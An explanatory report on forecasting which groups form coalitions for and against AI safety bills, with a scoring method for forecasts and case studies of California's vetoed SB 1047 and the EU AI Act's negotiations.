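# Predicting which political coalitions form around AI safety legislation

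## What counts as a coalition on a bill, and as predicting one?

AI safety legislation is meant to reduce the harm artificial intelligence might do, from chatbots that endanger children to highly capable models that could help someone build a weapon. Legislators in US states, in Congress and in the European Union have worked on such laws since the early 2020s. Companies, unions, charities and researchers take sides on them, and these are often not the sides that party or industry would suggest. A coalition on a bill is the set of groups and legislators who support it, or the set who oppose it, at a given time. Predicting a coalition means naming its members before they take a public position.

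### How a bill becomes law

California matters most among the states because many of the leading AI companies have their headquarters there. Its legislature has a 40-member Senate and an 80-member Assembly. A member introduces a bill, and the Rules Committee of that member's house sends it to a committee that handles the subject. A bill that costs the state money must also get through the Appropriations Committee. Each committee can pass the bill, amend it, vote it down or set it aside. Then the whole house votes. An ordinary bill needs 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, according to the California Energy Commission's legislative guide, and a bill that spends money or takes effect at once needs 27 and 54. The second house repeats the process, and if it changes the text, the first house must agree to the changes. The governor can then sign the bill, let it become law unsigned,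 or veto it. The legislature has 60 days to override a veto, which takes a two-thirds vote in each house, as the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill* explains.

Votes stop very few bills. The news site CalMatters (2024) counted 2,403 California bills that failed in the legislature in the 2023–24 session, and only 25 of them failed because a majority voted no. Another 1,045 failed in the "suspense file", where the two Appropriations Committees hold costly or awkward bills and then release some of them. Committee chairs never gave 668 a hearing, and their authors withdrew 364. Most of the rest stalled after a first hearing. CalMatters (2026) reported that in May 2026 the committees used the suspense file to stop 90 of 332 bills in the Senate and 169 of 637 in the Assembly. In California, a committee chair and the governor are each a veto point, meaning a person or body whose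 refusal alone can stop a bill.

EU law starts with a proposal from the European Commission, the Union's executive. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then have to agree on an identical text, as Del Monte (2021) explains in *Understanding trilogue*. The treaty allows up to three rounds of readings, but much of the bargaining happens in trilogue, a closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission. If Parliament and Council cannot agree, the proposal fails and only a new Commission proposal can restart the process, but the Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024) calls that outcome rare. Since EU proposals usually become law eventually, the main uncertainty for a forecaster is what the text will contain, whereas in California it is uncertain whether a bill will become law at all.

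### Allies, and groups that merely oppose the same text

Some groups on the same side of a bill share information, divide up the lobbying and sign joint letters, while others have never spoken. *Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates* (Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2008) defines a "side" as a set of actors who share a policy goal, whether or not they coordinate. The study drew on interviews with more than 300 lobbyists and officials in Washington about 98 randomly chosen issues and found 214 sides, typically two per issue, one wanting a change and one defending current policy.

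A coalition on a bill is looser still, because two groups can oppose the same bill for opposite reasons. Suppose a libertarian think tank opposes an AI bill because it regulates software at all, and a civil-rights group opposes it because the penalties are too small. They count as one coalition on the day of the vote, but they are not allies, and an amendment that doubles the penalties would probably split them. To predict that split, a forecaster needs to know something about why each group opposes the bill.

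Silence is also hard to interpret. Hojnacki and colleagues found that defenders of current policy lobby less than challengers do, and that some never mobilize because they see no real threat. A company missing from the list of opponents may have no objection to the bill, or it may think the bill won't pass.

### What the public record misses

The most convenient record of a bill's supporters and opponents is the analysis that California committee staff write before each hearing, which typically lists both. Staff draw heavily on letters, each written about one version of the bill, so the list may be wrong if its author amends the bill a week later. Conditional support is also hard to record. Hall, Basseches and colleagues (2024) had to code "support with amendments" as plain support in *CHORUS*, a dataset of nearly 13 million positions on bills in 17 states, not including California.

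Their data also suggest that groups present themselves differently in public and in private. In Colorado, which records both testimony at hearings and positions in lobbying filings, 7% of the positions in testimony were neutral, compared with 58% in the filings. Hall and colleagues think that some neutral groups want to negotiate over wording, which is easier away from a hearing room, and that others use the label to hide where they stand. Both seem plausible, and the filings alone are not enough to tell them apart.

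Federal filings are vaguer, because US law requires lobbyists to name the bills they worked on but not the side they took. *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates those positions for 2009 to 2022, using a language model to read the filings and a second model to infer positions from who lobbied with whom. About two-thirds of the 279,104 positions were neither support nor opposition; the group either wanted amendments or was only monitoring the bill. Only 4% were opposition, which is probably too low, since the second model was worst at recognizing opponents. Among positions that could be determined from the filing's wording alone, 7% were opposition.

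In California, roll calls, the recorded votes of individual legislators, provide little evidence of legislators' positions. Democrats there voted "no" less than 0.5% of the time in 2024, by CalMatters's count. A legislator who dislikes a bill can instead not vote, which has the same effect. The official record does not distinguish such a legislator from one who was ill, as CalMatters (2024) noted in a separate analysis of missed votes. State senator Tom Umberg told CBS News, in *Using new AI, grieving moms discover California lawmakers killed popular fentanyl bill*, that not voting is sometimes a polite way to vote no.

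Private bargaining leaves the least public record. CalMatters (2024) reported that participants in negotiations over one California bill had signed non-disclosure agreements, under which they could face legal action if they talked. A legislator then proposed a bill to ban such agreements. Only one Democrat voted against it, but it failed in committee because five others did not vote.

### Three things to predict

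A forecast about a bill can concern what position each group will take, which groups will form a coalition, or whether the bill will become law. People tend to confuse these, but success at predicting one is weak evidence of success at predicting another.

Take an invented bill, the Model Testing Act, which would make any company that spends over $100 million on training an AI model publish the results of its safety tests. On the day a state senator introduces it, a forecaster writes down a position for each of six groups and gives the bill a 70% chance of becoming law. She reasons that businesses will fight a new rule, that everyone else will like it, and that the author happens to chair the Appropriations Committee, where so many bills disappear. During the session the author exempts start-ups and protects companies that publish their tests from certain lawsuits. The governor signs the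 bill. The six groups finish as follows:

| Group | Forecast | Final position |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI developer | Oppose | Support |
| Start-up association | Oppose | Support |
| Developer of freely downloadable models | Oppose | Oppose |
| Labor federation | Support | Oppose |
| Child-safety charity | Support | Oppose |
| Society of AI researchers | Support | Support |

She was right about the law but about only two of the six groups' positions, where coin tosses would have got three right on average. Six groups make 15 pairs, and she correctly predicted whether the two groups would be on the same side in seven of them, slightly below the coin-toss average of 7.5. Her forecast of the outcome was still right because she based it on the author's committee post, which had nothing to do with the coalition.

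A forecast can also get every pair right and every position wrong. If she had predicted the opposite of all six final positions, she would have scored zero on positions and 15 out of 15 on pairs. Anyone who gets every position right, though, also gets every pair right.

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) also scores language models separately on whether an AI policy passes, which groups it affects, and whether each affected group gains or loses. A group that would gain from a bill may still withhold its support in the hope of a better one.

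### Four kinds of AI bill

Rules for frontier developers apply to the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, usually identified by the computing power or money used to train them. The best-known example is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. These firms bear the costs, while the benefit, a lower chance of disaster, is spread across everyone in amounts too small to notice. The groups with a strong reason to get involved are the AI companies, their investors, researchers who worry about catastrophe, and developers of open-weight models, who let anyone download and modify their models and fear liability for what others do with them.

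Rules for high-risk uses cover AI in decisions such as hiring, lending and medical care. They can apply to a bank or hospital that has never trained a model, so trade associations from across the economy have a stake, as do unions and civil-rights groups. Child-safety rules, such as limits on companion chatbots for minors, draw in parents and pediatricians. Opponents of these rules often cite privacy or free speech, since checking children's ages can mean checking everyone's.

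Preemption bills are different because they are federal measures that override state laws on the same subject, so the dispute is partly over who should regulate. That gives governors and state legislators of both parties a reason to defend their own authority.

The kind of bill matters because most groups take no position on most bills. Hall and colleagues stress that an anti-abortion group, for example, may share the general outlook behind hundreds of bills but take a position on only a few. Anyone predicting a coalition therefore has to predict which groups will get involved as well as which side they will take, and the kind of bill is probably the best early clue to who will get involved. The clue is imperfect because a law can mix kinds, as the EU AI Act does with its rules for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models, and an amendment can bring in a whole industry halfway through.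 A group's industry is also an imperfect guide. When Hall and colleagues sorted groups by the positions they had taken, the clusters often, but not always, followed industry lines.

### Scoring a forecast

A base rate is how often something happens across similar cases. California Globe's counts for the 2023–24 session add up to 4,821 bills introduced and 2,252 sent to the governor, who signed 1,907 and vetoed 345. A newly introduced bill had about a 40% chance of becoming law, and a bill that reached the governor had about an 85% chance. But an AI bill that rich companies oppose is not similar to the average California bill, and there are few past AI bills from which to calculate a separate rate.

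Crude base rates can still be hard to beat. Le and colleagues tested predictions for 99 AI bills with known outcomes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A rule based only on whether the bill was a US federal one scored 0.86, while a language model given the bill's text scored 0.80.

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - y)^2$$

Here $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and the score for a set of forecasts is their average. The forecaster gave the Model Testing Act a 0.7 probability of becoming law, and it did, so she scores $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

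A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate $b$ is off by $1-b$ when the event happens and by $b$ when it doesn't. Since the event happens a fraction $b$ of the time, the expected Brier score is $b(1-b)^2 + (1-b)b^2$, which simplifies to $b(1-b)$. That comes to 0.24 for newly introduced California bills and 0.13 for bills on the governor's desk. A score of 0.13 therefore shows no skill on the governor's decisions but would be impressive on newly introduced bills. For this reason, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn against comparing Brier scores across sets of questions with different base rates.

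### How hindsight spoils a backtest

The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to collect predictions and wait for the outcomes. With legislation that can take a year or two, so researchers often run a backtest instead, checking what a method would have predicted using only information available before the event. It is difficult to keep later information out of the test.

Some leaks come from the questions themselves. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question, posed as if in 2021, about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows that the grading takes place in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not be confirmed until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, leaked their answers in a similar way. The same mistake is easy to make with legislation. If a researcher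 asks in 2026 whether each of several states will pass a certain law before 2030, and keeps only the questions that already have an answer, every answer will be yes.

Search engines also leak information from after the cutoff. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020, pages about US politics ranked near the top, although the date became associated with politics only after the Capitol riot of 2021. Language models may have read about the outcome in training, and telling them to disregard it does not help much because, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) points out, they cannot reliably judge which of their knowledge dates from after the cutoff. Le and colleagues got their best result on passage, 0.96, from models trained after 64% of the bills had been decided, and they decline to call it a fully controlled test of forecasting.

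People are no better placed. A scholar who already knows that a company backed a bill can nearly always find an interest that explains it, and would have found a different one had the company opposed it. A fair backtest of predictions about AI bills would need at least these rules:

- Fix a date, and use only the version of the bill and the documents that existed on it.
- Choose bills by a rule that ignores fame and outcome, so that bills which vanished in committee count too.
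- Write down what a theory implies for each group before looking up what the group did.
- Use language models released before the date, since a stated training cutoff is not a guarantee.
- Compare the result with the base rate for bills at the same stage.
- Take the list of groups from earlier bills, and allow "no position" as an answer.

A careful researcher is most likely to make a mistake when choosing the list of groups. The obvious source is the committee's analysis of the bill, which includes only organizations that have already taken a position on it.

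## Who took which side on California's SB 1047?

On February 7, 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. Both houses passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. AI companies disagreed with some of their own employees over the bill, as did Democrats in the state legislature with prominent Democrats in Congress.

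### What the bill required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which until 2027 meant any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. After that, a state agency could change the number of operations, but the dollar figure would only rise with inflation. As far as outsiders could tell, no company had yet released such a model. Meta reported using about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold, to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024.

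Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol describing how it would test for dangerous abilities. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess the danger, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

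The bill's definition of "critical harm" covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

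The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $150 million of computing, those limits would be $15 million and $45 million, plus any damages. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers, required cloud companies to check the identity of customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model, and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

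### From 32–1 to a veto

Opposition in the legislature grew as the bill advanced. BillSponsor's bill history, *California Senate Bill 1047*, lists votes of 9–0, 11–0 and 5–0 in three Senate committees that spring, and 32–1 on the Senate floor on May 21. In the Assembly, the privacy committee passed it 8–0 in June, the Judiciary Committee 9–1 in July, and the Appropriations Committee 11–3 on August 15, with many amendments. The full Assembly passed it 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day. Newsom then vetoed the bill, and the legislature did not override him.

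For the May vote in the Senate, the California Chamber of Commerce's annual scorecard, CalChamber (2024), lists each senator's vote and party. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) has the official roll call for August 28. Together they give this breakdown:

| Vote | Party | Yes | No | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, May 21 | Democrats | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| Senate, May 21 | Republicans | 2 | 1 | 5 |
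| Assembly, August 28 | Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Assembly, August 28 | Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |

(The scorecard, printed in October, lists Senator Marie Alvarado-Gil as a Republican, but she was a Democrat until August and the table counts her as one.)

Most Republican senators did not vote on SB 1047, so the Senate was less united than the 32–1 vote suggests. Five days earlier, all five Democrats on the Senate Appropriations Committee had voted yes and both Republicans had abstained, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). When the Chamber opposes a bill, its scorecard credits legislators who were present but did not vote yes.

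The Assembly vote is more informative because seven of the 53 Democrats who voted on the bill (13%) voted no, which Democratic legislators hardly ever do. Another nine did not vote, though two of them were out sick. Four of the seven who voted no had sided with the Chamber at least 60% of the time on its priority bills that year, so a forecaster could have identified them as friendly to business. Kevin McCarty, who also voted no, had sided with the Chamber only 30% of the time. Two others, Evan Low and Luz Rivas, were running for the seats of retiring members of Congress who had just signed a letter against the bill, though that may be a coincidence.

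Wiener's office called the Assembly vote bipartisan, though only two Republicans voted for the bill. Nine senators voted against it on August 29, which matches the number of Republicans then in the Senate. If those nine were the Republicans, then Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh and Scott Wilk, who had both voted yes in May, changed sides.

Opposition to the bill grew even as the bill got weaker. The Senate offers the clearest comparison because the same 40 people voted twice. The noes rose from one in May to nine in August, although the August text was easier on developers. Few of the eventual opponents had probably started to fight the bill by May, so that month's roll call did not reflect most of the opposition. Companies that had ignored it as one of several hundred Senate bills had a reason to pay attention once it reached the Assembly. This fits the finding by Hojnacki and colleagues that defenders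 of current policy often stay quiet until they see a real threat.

### The supporters

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that help draft it and campaign for it. Senator Scott Wiener's office listed three for SB 1047 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Encode Justice is a youth organization. Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic inequality, and its director, Teri Olle, supported the bill as a way to hold "Big Tech" accountable for its unchecked power. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology could share Olle's view while disagreeing with the Center for AI Safety about nearly everything else.

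Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, were the best-known scientists who supported the bill. Hinton said the risks called for "legislation with real teeth". In the same press release, Wiener described the bill as a light touch that would put into law what the largest companies had already promised voluntarily. Hinton's description appealed to people who feared the technology, while Wiener's was aimed at legislators worried about driving it out of California.

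Labor unions also supported SB 1047, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the California branch of the service workers' union SEIU, although the bill did not address jobs or digital copies of performers. In September, more than 100 actors, directors and other entertainers signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it.

More than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, which meant many of them were publicly contradicting their employers. A model that assigns each company a single position can still predict what the company's lobbyist will do, but it will miss these employees, whose expertise gave the bill's supporters much of their credibility.

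Musk endorsed the bill in late August, even though his company xAI was likely to train models it covered. He said it was a tough call but that California should "probably" pass it. He was also suing OpenAI at the time, and a law that slowed the whole field might have helped xAI as a late entrant. But he had been calling for AI regulation for about a decade before he had an AI company to protect, so the simpler explanation is that he sincerely supported the bill.

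### The opponents

OpenAI, Google and Meta, which were all developing models that the bill might cover, opposed it. OpenAI was the last of the three to take a public position. In a letter to Wiener on August 21, it said the federal government should regulate frontier models and the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill. He added that leaving the state would be pointless because the bill applied to any company doing business there.

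Investors in start-ups fought hard against the bill, even though almost no start-up could spend $100 million on training a model. Andreessen Horowitz, one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms, led the campaign, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young companies, organized a letter from founders. They argued that start-ups build products on models made by others, often free ones, and would suffer if the makers became more cautious about releasing them. A forecaster who looked only at which companies the bill regulated would not have expected these investors to get involved.

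The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a letter sent to Assembly members shortly before the vote on behalf of a coalition of business groups, makes the broadest case against the bill. The Chamber objected to regulating AI technology itself and to California acting separately from the federal government. It predicted high compliance costs and said that other countries might take the lead. It also claimed that the definition of critical harm was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns. That is doubtful, because under the final text a phishing campaign would qualify only if it caused mass casualties or around half a billion dollars in damage.

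Free-market think tanks such as the R Street Institute predictably opposed the bill for similar reasons. Opposition from Democrats in Congress was more surprising. Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, complained that the bill dealt with hypothetical catastrophes and neglected existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. She and seven other House Democrats from California then asked Newsom to veto it. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", and within a week the Chamber was quoting her to Democrats in the Assembly.

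Lofgren and the Chamber were in the same coalition against SB 1047, but Lofgren's complaint, taken at face value, was an argument for regulating AI in hiring and lending. The Chamber was fighting such regulation that same month. Its scorecard lists AB 2930, a bill on automated decisions that affect people, among the bills it opposed.

### Three opponents for every supporter

More than three times as many organizations went on record against SB 1047 as for it, but Assembly members voted for it three to one.

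The tally measures how many organizations each side persuaded to sign on. This is easier for business, because a statewide chamber can circulate a letter and collect signatures from local chambers and trade associations with little effort from any of them. A company can also count more than once, as Google did by opposing the bill in its own name and belonging to trade associations that opposed it. Among supporters, a union with hundreds of thousands of members counts as one, and Hinton, who signed as an individual, may not count at all.

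A count of the groups on each side doesn't show how much each group cared, and some of the positions may have been out of date because SB 1047 went through ten rounds of amendment. The count is still useful, because a governor can see from a long list of business opponents how many people he will annoy if he signs. This matters more to him than to an Assembly member from a safe district, because he has to run the state's economy.

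Supporters of the bill and the Chamber each commissioned polls with differently worded questions, and each side's polls favored its position, so polling did not settle which side the public was on.

### Why open-source advocates objected

Meta and some smaller developers release open-weight models. Users can fine-tune these models (train them further on their own data), which makes them useful to start-ups and universities. But once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model or see how people use it. Much of SB 1047 was based on the assumption that developers keep control of their models.

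The most serious objection was that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models. The Chamber gave the example of a stranger who fine-tunes a model on chemical or nuclear weapons data that the original developer had deliberately left out. It compared the developer to an engine maker who has to guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car around the engine.

The comparison fits the earlier drafts better than the final one. The earlier drafts required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, which does sound like a guarantee. The August amendments replaced this with "reasonable care", the usual standard in American negligence law, under which a manufacturer that took sensible precautions is not at fault merely because something went wrong. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, added in *SB 1047 August 15 Author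 Amendments Overview* that a developer would be responsible only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm, and not if the attacker could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily. Calvin had reason to make the bill sound mild, but the final text supports him on this point.

It doesn't remove the whole problem. The attacker in the Chamber's example probably could not have trained a $100 million model from scratch, so he downloaded one. A court might well find that the original model had materially enabled him. The case would then depend on whether the developer had taken reasonable care. One factor the bill listed for judging this was how the developer's safety protocol compared with those of other developers of equally powerful models. Many of those competitors would be running closed models, where they can monitor users and cut them off, so an open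 developer could reasonably worry that its protocol would compare poorly.

Critics also objected to the shutdown requirement. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* in August that developers would hesitate to build on a model if someone might later switch it off, and that this "kill switch" would devastate open-source development. Wiener had a good answer, because he had amended the bill so that a full shutdown covered only training and the models the developer itself controlled, not copies on other people's computers. The bill did require cloud companies to be able to shut down the machines of customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, but this would not affect someone running a downloaded model on a few rented processors.

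Developers who fine-tuned other people's models also feared that they would inherit the original developer's duties. Wiener responded by adding a fixed $10 million threshold. If a company spent $150 million training a model and published it, a university that spent $2 million fine-tuning it would have no duties under the bill. A rival that spent $12 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would become the developer of a new covered model, with its own duties. Calvin stressed that no agency could later change the $10 million threshold. He also pointed out that a developer's earlier fine-tuning of an open model, which outsiders may know nothing about, would not count toward a later user's total.

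This gave small developers most of what they wanted but did not help Meta. If the university has no duties, only the developer that published the original model is responsible for the modified one, and the final bill required that developer's safety protocol to cover such modifications, including the removal of safeguards. To comply, a company releasing open weights would have to be fairly confident that its model was safe even after someone had removed its safeguards.

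Supporters thought this was right, because a company that cannot take a model back should be surer of it before releasing it. Critics thought nobody could ever be that sure about a sufficiently capable model, so the rule would gradually become a ban. The two sides mostly agreed about how the bill worked, but they disagreed about how dangerous the next open models would be, which nobody could measure in 2024, and about how much would be lost if companies kept them closed. This helps explain why redrafting eased objections about the shutdown duty and fine-tuning but hardly reduced Meta's opposition.

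### Who moved after the August amendments

Anthropic was the only large AI company that changed its position on the bill. In July it sent Wiener a list of amendments and said it would support the bill if he made them. Its most important request was that the state punish companies whose carelessness led to a catastrophe instead of policing their precautions in advance. It also asked him to remove the Frontier Model Division, a new agency that would have supervised developers.

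Wiener accepted much of the list on August 15. According to Calvin, the amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and removed the perjury penalty for false statements to the state. They abolished the Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. They also removed a rule requiring developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices. The bill kept some provisions that Anthropic had wanted removed, such as identity checks on people renting large amounts of computing power. The Attorney General could also still ask a court to stop a dangerous release before anyone was hurt.

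In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" (quoted in The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill*). He added that the company was not certain of this, and he did not ask Newsom to sign. Anthropic's position is probably best described as "no longer opposed".

The Chamber acknowledged that the amendments had dealt with perjury and the timing of tests, but it still opposed the bill, writing that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix it. Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Li and the House Democrats also remained opposed, and OpenAI announced its opposition six days after the amendments.

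The opponents' objections help explain which of them changed position. Anthropic had asked for changes to specific sections. OpenAI and the Chamber argued that states should not regulate frontier models, an objection that no amendment to a state bill can resolve. But OpenAI's letter and the Chamber's alert both came after the amendments, so a forecaster in July could not have compared them with Anthropic's list of changes. The list alone suggested that Anthropic could be won over, although opponents sometimes send long lists of amendments only to delay a bill.

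Wiener's concessions seem to have lost him little support among his allies. All three sponsors and Hinton still praised the bill on August 28, after he had removed the new agency and most of the penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. They may have decided that a weaker law was better than none. Wiener gained one lukewarm letter from Anthropic, but the bill still did not become law.

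### Why did Newsom veto it?

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, more specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to large models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, even when they did something trivial. The Chamber had made a very similar argument in August, writing that the bill equated size with risk and was therefore both too broad and too narrow.

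OpenAI and the Chamber wanted to leave the matter to the federal government, but Newsom wrote that California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He also agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public. On the same day, he announced that a group of experts, including Li, would help California develop a different approach.

Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", and other supporters of the bill blamed lobbying by wealthy technology companies and investors. Some pointed to Newsom's presumed ambition to run for president, for which he would need donors and the goodwill of people like Pelosi. Opponents thought he had simply recognized a badly designed bill.

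Newsom's stated reasons don't fully explain his veto very well. If the problem was that SB 1047 left out small models, the obvious remedy was a broader bill, and the veto left those models unregulated. A year later he signed a successor, SB 53, which also singled out models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Unless he changed his mind in between, he can't have thought that a size threshold was disqualifying in itself.

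SB 53 left out most of the burden that companies had complained about, including the shutdown duty and the annual audits. This fits Newsom's repeated warnings about overregulation. At a San Francisco conference in late May, he said that overregulating AI could put the state in a "perilous position". In September, with SB 1047 on his desk, he told a technology conference that he worried about the bill's chilling effect, particularly on open source. In his veto message, he barely mentioned open source but warned about curtailing innovation.

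The evidence suggests that the governor was unwilling to impose duties that much of the industry said would slow it down. It is much harder to tell whether the industry persuaded or pressured him, because both would have led to the same veto and most of the relevant conversations were private. His May speech is some evidence that the summer's lobbying didn't change his mind, since he gave it before Meta, Y Combinator and the members of Congress sent their letters.

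## How did the sides on the EU AI Act form and shift?

The fight over SB 1047 lasted less than eight months. The EU AI Act took three years to pass, from April 2021 to May 2024, and EU legislators amended it in 2026, so many of the same groups had to take a position several times. Unlike California, Europe also has a record of what hundreds of organizations wanted before anyone had written a bill.

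### What 505 organizations wanted in 2020

In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper outlining its early plans for regulating AI and invited comments until June. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analyzes the responses. Of an initial 1,216, it excludes those from private citizens, from outside the EU and from anonymous respondents. That leaves 505 organizations: 201 companies and business associations, 109 NGOs, 85 academic institutions, and 110 others, including trade unions and public authorities.

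The questionnaire used a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). Six questions asked about worries, for example that AI might discriminate, endanger people's safety or act in ways nobody could explain. Another six asked how important it was for the law to set mandatory requirements, such as human oversight, record-keeping and good training data. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each organization's answers to each set and estimated a mean for each type of organization:

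| Type of organization | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses worried less than everyone else and wanted laxer rules, but the typical business still called mandatory requirements important, with a score of 4.18. Technology companies did too. They scored 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference that could be due to chance.

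Businesses differed more from the other groups in countries with strong commercial AI sectors. As the study's index of sector strength rose from 0 to 10, the predicted business score for mandatory requirements fell from 4.4 to 4.1, and the score for concern fell from 4.1 to 3.8. Tallberg and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that businesses in those countries have more to gain from permissive rules, while NGOs and unions there have seen more of what can go wrong with AI.

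A company could call human oversight "very important" without knowing how the law would define it or what it would cost, and no respondent had to choose between safety and innovation. The ranking of the groups is therefore more trustworthy than their absolute scores. A forecaster in 2020 could have used the ranking to predict that businesses would ask for weaker rules than NGOs, but not to predict the biggest fight over the Act, which concerned a kind of model that few policymakers were thinking about at the time.

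### From proposal to law

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending and policing. Those requirements were much like the ones in the questionnaire. Chatbots and a few other systems had to be labelled as AI, and the proposal added no requirements for most other uses.

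The Council agreed on its position in December 2022. Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, and negotiators for the two institutions reached a deal that December. The ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed the final text in February 2024. Parliament approved it on March 13, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions, and ministers gave the Council's final approval on May 21.

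Almost nobody tried to stop the Act altogether. Most groups wanted an AI law but disagreed about its contents. In June 2023, about 150 business executives signed an open letter warning that Parliament's version would hold Europe back, but they asked for laxer rules rather than none. A forecaster therefore had to predict groups' positions on particular chapters, not just whether they supported or opposed the Act.

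### The dispute over general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, which officials then usually called a foundation model, does not fit easily into a law organized by use. If a company builds a hiring tool on an OpenAI model, the tool is high-risk, but much of what might go wrong with it depends on the model, and the company can't inspect how OpenAI trained it. Officials and OpenAI had both noticed this problem before ChatGPT existed. In September 2022 OpenAI told the Commission that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, according to documents *Time* published in 2023.

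The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 turned the regulation of general-purpose AI from a technical question into a political one. The Council adopted its position a week later and left most of the details on general-purpose AI for the Commission to settle later. Parliament had six more months to react, and its version required the makers of foundation models to assess and reduce the risks and to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

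Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, proposed a compromise with stricter requirements for more powerful models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) described how the talks progressed on this basis until November, when Germany, France and Italy turned against it under pressure from their domestic AI companies. The three governments wanted codes of conduct that would initially carry no sanctions, according to a paper that Euractiv (2023) obtained. They called this "mandatory self-regulation", but the rules would have bound only companies that chose to sign, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reports that signatories would have had to publish data sheets about their models, including the intended uses and the results of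 bias studies.

Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reports that the governments' stated reason was that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. This was a reasonable argument, since the Commission had designed the whole Act around uses. It also suited Mistral, founded in Paris in April 2023, and Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, which were building foundation models with far less money than their American rivals. Both companies wanted the law to regulate applications, not the models themselves. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, publicly argued that the Act should remain a product safety law. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it.

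National industry explains the positions of France and Germany well. This explanation fits the finding by Tallberg and colleagues about countries with strong AI sectors, although they studied organizations rather than governments. It does not explain the position of Italy, which had no comparable company.

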